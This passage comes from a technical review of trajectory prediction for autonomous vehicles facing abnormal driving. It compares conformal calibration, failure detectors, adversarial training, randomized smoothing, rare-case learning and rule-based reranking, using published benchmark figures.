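where $\bar E$ is the share of true paths that have fallen outside their regions so far, $\alpha$ is the target share (here 10 percent) and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If 30 percent of paths have fallen outside, the regions grow.

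The table shows how often the regions contained the true path in the Argoverse data, against a target of 90 percent.

| Predictor | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60% | 83% |
| LaneGCN | 50% | 75% |
| LBA | 57% | 72% |
| LBF | 57% | 72% |

The adjustment helped all four predictors, but they remained well short of the target. With LaneGCN, a fixed conformal factor did worse than no adjustment, covering only 40 percent. This is surprising because the calibration and test scenes come from the same dataset, and the researchers did not deliberately introduce a shift. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to distribution shift but do not measure how much the two sets differ.

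Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Environments Shift* that adaptive methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. If abnormal driving made up 10 percent of the forecasts, a method could miss all of those forecasts and still meet a 90 percent target. The researchers instead measure a condition such as traffic density, generate synthetic traffic to match it, and calibrate the prediction regions on that traffic with an added safety margin. This could help when a whole junction becomes busier, but measuring such conditions does not reveal that a particular driver is about to swerve.

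Wider prediction regions also make the ego vehicle more cautious. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) notes that other drivers adapt to this caution, which causes a further distribution shift and can undermine the calibration.

### Alarms only for failures that matter

A detector that reacts to every large prediction error will also raise an alarm when a car turns harmlessly away. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) therefore monitor the cost the planner assigns to a situation, which rises when another vehicle comes close or a collision approaches. The predictor supplies $M$ possible futures for each vehicle, and the planner calculates the cost of each. The detector later compares the actual cost with the predicted costs and raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as $M-n$ of them.

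If a car that the predictor expected to stay in its lane turns into the ego vehicle's path, the actual cost exceeds nearly all the predicted costs and the alarm sounds. If the car turns the other way, the cost falls and no alarm sounds.

Farid and colleagues define a failure as an actual cost in the top share $p$ of the predictor's full cost distribution. The probability of a false alarm is then at most

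$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i},$$

and the probability of missing a failure is at most one minus this sum. With $p=5$ percent, $M=100$ and $n=1$, the limits are 3.7 percent for false alarms and 96.3 percent for misses. Raising $n$ to 9 reverses them, to about 97 and 3 percent. The mathematics can thus promise few false alarms or few misses, but not both.

In practice the detector achieved both fairly well. The researchers ran it on 260 nuPlan scenarios and judged by eye which of 2,568 forecasts contained errors that mattered. Its AUROC was 0.946, against 0.864 for a time-to-collision rule and 0.693 for a detector that flagged any unlikely movement. At its best setting, its false-alarm rate was 8.4 percent and it missed 7.9 percent of failures. Only 3.5 percent of the forecasts were failures, so these rates imply about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones. When the researchers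 used the formula to limit misses to 5 percent, the detector missed 13.9 percent, because the forecasts people judged to be harmful failures did not match those with the top 5 percent of costs.

The detector misses errors that make the ego vehicle too cautious. If the predictor wrongly predicts that a car will cut in, the ego vehicle may brake unnecessarily, but the actual cost will be lower than predicted, so the detector will not raise an alarm. Ivanovic and Pavone's weighted error has the opposite weakness because it gives no extra weight to missed threats.

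### How much time an alarm leaves

The detection delays in the CUSUM studies leave out part of the wait, because ADE averages the error over the whole prediction horizon and a vehicle can calculate it only after that horizon has passed. The horizon was 12 steps, or six seconds, in the nuScenes tests by Guo and colleagues. A vehicle could use the error over the first half-second instead, but early errors are small even when a forecast is badly wrong.

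The earlier example of a car braking from 10 m/s to a stop in two seconds shows the problem. Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 metres behind, also travelling at 10 m/s, when the braking begins. At that moment it forecasts that the car will keep a constant velocity, and it then checks that forecast every half-second with the CUSUM from the first example.

| Time | Error | CUSUM | Braking the ego vehicle would need from then on |
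|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.6 m | 0 | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 2.5 m | 1.0 | 5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 5.6 m | 8.3 | 10 m/s² |

With a threshold of 3, 5 or 7, the alarm comes after 1.5 seconds. The ego vehicle would then have to brake at 10 m/s², more than tyres can provide at a friction coefficient of 0.7. A new forecast after half a second, using the car's reduced speed, would have been far more useful than an alarm about the old one. CUSUM is better suited to detecting a driver who weaves for ten seconds, or a junction where forecasts keep failing.

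A detector can save time by looking for unfamiliar motion in the observed history. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) splits that history in two and has a small network predict the second half from the first. The detector's score measures how much training on that case would change the network's parameters. On the Shifts dataset, whose test scenes include new cities and weather, the score reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method. Using the prediction error alone gave 0.51, about the same as guessing. In a highway simulator, the score also warned of collisions one second ahead, but it cannot detect a manoeuvre that has not yet begun.

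The vehicle also needs a safe response to an alarm. Guo and colleagues suggest returning control to a human driver, but a driverless taxi has none, and a passenger could hardly take over in a second. Guo and Su leave safe fallback manoeuvres to future work. Braking hard is not always safe, since it left the Cruise robotaxi stopped in the path of the oncoming car.

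## Training predictors for abnormal behaviour

Several research groups have tried to improve forecasts rather than detect failed ones, either by changing how they train the predictor or by correcting its output.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns attacks on a predictor into training examples. An algorithm computes an attack on each recorded history, and the training procedure then adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce the resulting error. With $N$ training examples, the goal is

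$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le d}\;L\big(g_\theta(X_i+\delta_i),\,Y_i\big),$$

where $g_\theta$ is the predictor with weights $\theta$, $X_i$ a recorded history, $Y_i$ the future that followed, $L$ the training error and $d$ the largest shift allowed. The maximum picks the worst permitted path for the current weights, and the minimum looks for weights that make this worst case as mild as possible.

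Cao, Xu and colleagues, who also developed AdvDO, found in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) that adversarial training works poorly on trajectory predictors unless it is modified. They worked mainly with AgentFormer, which uses random numbers to generate different futures. This randomness hides the direction in which an attack should move, so the attacks found during training are weak. The researchers therefore fixed the random input at its average value while computing each attack. They also trained on unaltered histories at the same time, penalised differences between the network's internal summaries of altered and unaltered histories, and generated extra drivable paths with a vehicle model.

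The table gives AgentFormer's average error in metres on nuScenes, for the best of five predictions. The researchers trained a separate model for each displacement limit.

| Training | Unaltered (0.5 m model) | Attack up to 0.5 m | Unaltered (1 m model) | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| Basic adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.56 | 6.81 |
| Full method | 1.91 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 2.86 |

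With the 0.5-metre limit, the full method cut the error under attack by 46 percent and raised the error on unaltered histories by 3 percent. Basic adversarial training raised the error on unaltered histories by 35 percent, which would be hard to accept in a vehicle that mostly meets ordinary traffic. In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, fixing the random input accounted for most of the extra robustness, while the other changes mainly restored accuracy on unaltered histories.

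When Cao and colleagues connected the AgentFormer predictor to a planner and attacked it over several consecutive forecasts, the ordinary model led to 10 collisions and the retrained one to none. The test attacks were a stronger version of the training attacks, with 20 search steps instead of two. The study included no abnormal human driving. AgentFormer has since fallen well behind newer models in accuracy, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

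Adversarial training could even make some abnormal driving harder to predict. The algorithm alters the history but leaves the recorded future unchanged, so the predictor learns to ignore small movements. A driver drifting out of a lane at 0.3 m/s moves 0.6 metres sideways during a two-second history. This is within the 1-metre limit, so the predictor might be slower to recognise the drift. Cao and colleagues did not test for this.

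Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, point out that many adversarially trained models resist only the type of attack they were trained on. To address this, they make separate parts of the network's internal summary represent two driving concepts: the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and whether the car is going straight, moving left or moving right. Training gives more weight to errors in which an attack makes the network mistake one direction for another.

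Jiao and colleagues report that this reduced the effect of attacks by up to 73 percent and also helped against types of attack absent from training. Some types push the forecast sideways, some push it forwards or backwards, and others maximise the error. All of them are small computed changes to a normal path, so the result shows that the defence generalises from one attack to another, but doesn't show that it would help with a driver making a U-turn.

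### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can make a predictor more robust without retraining it. The vehicle makes $N$ copies of a history, adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each, runs the predictor on every copy and averages the results:

$$\bar g(X)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g(X+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

An attack often depends on a precise sequence of positions, which the noise disrupts. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets how far the copies deviate from the original.

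In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested randomized smoothing with 20 noisy copies. They used the drivable attacks from the earlier Delft study on recordings of left turns in a driving simulator and of German roundabouts from the rounD dataset. They added noise either to the car's positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration, and in the second case used a vehicle model to calculate the positions.

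The table shows average errors in metres before and after smoothing, without retraining. The results are for position noise with Trajectron++ and control noise with ADAPT, each at the lowest noise level.

| Predictor and data | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
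| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

Smoothing helped under every attack in the table, with gains ranging from 2 to 72 percent. In three of the four rows it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered data, but it nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error on ordinary roundabout traffic. According to the abstract, accuracy on unaltered data does not suffer, though Schumann and colleagues mention the exception in their results. Retraining Trajectron++ with control noise lowered its roundabout error under the 1-metre attack to 1.10 metres, but its error without an attack was still 0.38 metres, more than three times the original.

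The wrong kind of noise can increase prediction error more than the attack does. Adding the highest level of control noise without retraining raised Trajectron++'s error under the 0.25-metre roundabout attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. Anyone using the method would have to tune it for each predictor and check it on ordinary traffic.

Averaging also causes a problem when a driver could do two different things. If half the noisy copies produce a forecast that the car will end up 8 metres to the left, and the other half that it will go straight on, the average ends 4 metres to the left, where the car may be unlikely to go. Such ambiguous histories are common just as a driver begins an unexpected manoeuvre.

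Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, avoid such blends by grouping the predicted paths and selecting a typical path from each group. Their method, which they tested on pedestrians, also gives a mathematical guarantee. If the forecast is close enough to the true path for at least a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, then it will remain so for at least half of them after any change to the input smaller than

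$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.4$ metres and $p=0.99$, $R$ is 0.93 metres. This is a budget for all the positions together. If only the eight past positions of one pedestrian change, and all by the same amount, each can move 33 centimetres. The calculation needs the true future path, so it can certify a predictor on test data but cannot vouch for a forecast on the road. It also assumes that this future stays the same, so the guarantee does not cover a person who changes course.

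### Learning more from rare cases

Ordinary training minimises the average error, and rare manoeuvres contribute little to an average. SafeShift's remedy was to give risky scenes more weight. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, look for rare cases in three ways:

- how far an existing predictor's best forecast ends from the true position;
- how close the vehicle comes to a collision, measured by the inverse of time-to-collision;
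- how abrupt its motion is, measured by its largest jerk and rate of turning.

Prediction error and collision risk identify quite different cases. When Rao and colleagues took the top 5 percent by each measure, only 1.4 percent of the combined cases were in both groups. Selecting only by prediction error would therefore miss most of the cases with high collision risk, and selecting only by collision risk would miss most of those with high prediction error.

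During training, a small network uses the three scores to choose how to alter a copy of each history. It can reduce the path to its main bends, shift it, delete some points or keep only a part. The predictor learns to produce similar internal summaries for the original and the altered copy, and different ones for other cases. An algorithm regularly sorts the summaries into five groups, and training then concentrates on cases in the same group whose summaries still differ. The vehicle does not need to run these steps on the road.

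On the hardest 1 percent of nuScenes cases, SAIL's final error after two seconds was 1.58 metres, 28.8 percent lower than the next best method's 2.22 metres. SAIL lost little accuracy on ordinary cases. Outside the hardest 5 percent, its average error was 0.16 metres, against 0.14 for the best competitor, but its final error was slightly lower.

Rao and colleagues also report errors for several kinds of abrupt manoeuvre by real drivers, so their tests are more relevant to abnormal driving than tests with computed attacks. The table compares the final error after six seconds for SAIL and an earlier predictor, Q-EANet.

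| Manoeuvre | Q-EANet | SAIL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.14 m | 1.01 m | 11% |
| Abrupt deceleration | 1.15 m | 1.08 m | 6% |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.64 m | 1.41 m | 14% |
| Sharp turn | 1.37 m | 1.28 m | 7% |
| Normal driving | 0.89 m | 0.78 m | 12% |

SAIL was more accurate than Q-EANet in every category, but it improved less on abrupt deceleration and sharp turns than on normal driving. Q-EANet's error for abrupt deceleration was 1.29 times its error for normal driving, and SAIL's was 1.38 times. At this horizon, SAIL seems to be a better predictor in general but not much more robust to abrupt manoeuvres. Many of these manoeuvres may not be anomalous.

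The researchers then ranked the cases for each model by that model's errors. In SAIL's worst 1 percent of cases, the best of its five predictions was 17.2 metres from the true position after six seconds. Q-EANet, the next best model, was 18.8 metres off in its own worst 1 percent.

Some of the remaining failures happened when an obstacle or a braking vehicle was hidden from view. SAIL predicted that the target would continue at nearly constant speed, but the target made an emergency stop. Others happened at open intersections with little surrounding traffic, where SAIL had no information about the traffic signals. In one, it predicted that a car would drive on, but the car stopped at the line. Stopping there is ordinary driving, so the missing information would help the predictor more than training on rare cases would. Rao and colleagues suggest getting this information by radio from other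 vehicles and from traffic signals.

### Correcting forecasts with traffic rules

A predictor often includes a good path among its six modes but ranks it too low. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, use traffic rules to change the ranking without retraining the predictor. A language model turns a written description of the rules into a logic program, which estimates how likely each path is to comply with them. The new probability of path $k$ is

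$$p_k^{\text{new}}\propto p_k\,(6\,r_k)^w,$$

where $p_k$ is the predictor's own probability and $r_k$ is the compliance score, scaled so that the six scores add up to 1. A separate network decides whether to apply the correction ($w=1$) or leave the forecast alone ($w=0$).

Kohaut and colleagues tested the method on 24,984 Argoverse 2 cases with the predictors DeMo, Polaris and QCNet. They measured the average error of the top-ranked path plus a penalty for low confidence. The correction reduced this score by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent overall. In the 10 percent of cases each predictor had handled worst, the gain was 9 to 19 times the average. In one of these cases, a bus drove straight through a junction, and the correction moved the right path from last place to first.

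Applying the correction to every case made all three predictors worse. If the researchers had known in advance when it would help, the gain would have been 9 to 21 times as large. The method's main limitation therefore seems to be the difficulty of recognising when a road user will follow the rules as written.

That limitation matters most for abnormal driving. Suppose a predictor gives a car a 60 percent chance of staying in its lane and a 40 percent chance of crossing into oncoming traffic, and the compliance score for staying is nine times as high. The correction changes the probabilities to 93 and 7 percent. If the driver is drunk and crosses over, the ego vehicle will be less prepared than it would have been without the correction. When all six paths break the rules to the same degree, the scores are equal and the correction leaves the predictor's probabilities unchanged, but this does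 not help when only some of the paths break them. The Frenet method for altered roads has a similar bias towards expected behaviour.

Kohaut and colleagues broke down their results by type of road user and by the size of the original error, but not by whether the road user obeyed the rules. A badly predicted case may involve a law-abiding driver, so the gains in the worst-predicted tenth of cases are not evidence that the method helps with abnormal driving.

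### Practice in reactive simulation

A model that controls a car can also make small errors that take the car into positions absent from its training data. Yadav and Meisen address this problem for predictions of the ego vehicle's own path, which the vehicle then follows. Their results do not cover predictions of other drivers' behaviour.

During training, the model predicts six seconds of the ego vehicle's motion, and a simulated car follows the predicted path for two seconds. The model then predicts again from where the car ends up, and the training procedure rewards it for returning to the path the human driver took. A second network controls half of the nearby vehicles, which react to the ego vehicle, and the other half repeat their recorded motion.

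The researchers compared this closed-loop training with ordinary training on fixed recordings. The table gives the share of six-second runs with a collision on nuScenes and DeepScenario, a set of drone recordings from busy intersections. The replanning interval is the time between new paths for the car.

| Replanning interval | nuScenes, ordinary | nuScenes, closed-loop | DeepScenario, ordinary | DeepScenario, closed-loop |
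|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s (one path only) | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

With replanning every second, closed-loop training cut collisions by 27.0 percent on nuScenes and 79.5 percent on DeepScenario. On nuScenes, it did not take the car further from the human driver's path. The DeepScenario reduction is so large mainly because frequent replanning had made the ordinary model much worse. When each model uses its best replanning interval, the reduction is 20 percent on nuScenes and only 8 percent on DeepScenario.

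Yadav and Meisen argue that frequent replanning lets the ego vehicle adapt to unforeseen behaviour by other drivers. This is plausible, because a new path can replace one based on a wrong expectation. But in their tests, they replayed recorded motion for all the other vehicles and did not add abnormal drivers. The results show that the model recovers better from its own errors, but this may not help it respond to other drivers' mistakes.

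### Can training cover manoeuvres nobody has listed?

Training covers only the disturbances that researchers choose, whether they are shifts of up to a metre, random noise or abrupt manoeuvres from recordings, and drivers can behave in other ways. A training set with sudden braking, weaving and wrong-way driving, for example, may not include a car reversing out of a junction. The number of cases also grows quickly when behaviours are combined. R-U-MAAD's thirteen abnormal classes allow 78 pairs when two cars behave abnormally in different ways, before counting road layouts or timings. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues gave the same warning about training on input faults.

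A predictor may not need to be trained on every manoeuvre. A car braking at 5 m/s² moves in much the same way whether its driver has seen a child or dropped a phone. If the training data covers enough speeds, turns and road layouts, a manoeuvre missing from the data may still be a new combination of movements that are in it.

In tests with computed attacks, *STEP* found that larger and more diverse training data reduced the harm. The type of model also mattered. ADAPT's accuracy changed little under attacks of up to half a metre that had been computed against other models, while the other predictors were sensitive even to small shifts. Varied training data also helped in Feng and colleagues' cross-dataset tests. However, none of these tests trained a predictor on one kind of abnormal human driving and tested it on another.

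Training on a wide range of abnormal behaviour seems most likely to help once a manoeuvre is visible in the observed history, because the predictor can then continue that motion. It will probably help less with a wrong-way driver approaching a junction, whose next move depends on whether they have noticed their mistake. If a manoeuvre begins without warning after the history ends, training can at best teach the predictor to assign it the right probability.

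Adding many abnormal examples can distort that probability. Suppose one driver in a hundred brakes hard in a certain situation, and the researchers include each of those cases 20 times in the training data. Braking then makes up 20 of every 119 cases, so a predictor that learns the data perfectly will assign it a probability of about 17 percent instead of 1 percent. Dividing the predicted odds by 20 would correct this, but only if the researchers know how common the braking is on real roads.

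A simulator would allow a direct test of whether broad coverage generalises. Researchers could train a predictor on ordinary traffic and every abnormal manoeuvre except one, then test it on the one they left out. They would need two other predictors for comparison, one trained only on ordinary traffic and one trained on all the manoeuvres. If their errors on the missing manoeuvre are $E_{\text{ordinary}}$, $E_{\text{left out}}$ and $E_{\text{all}}$, the share of the possible improvement that carries over is

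$$\frac{E_{\text{ordinary}}-E_{\text{left out}}}{E_{\text{ordinary}}-E_{\text{all}}}.$$

If the errors were 8, 5 and 4 metres, for example, 75 percent of the improvement would carry over. Repeating the test for each manoeuvre would show which ones need their own training examples. The test should use a town absent from training, as the PlanT 2.0 results suggest, and include ordinary traffic to measure any accuracy lost on normal driving because of the extra training.
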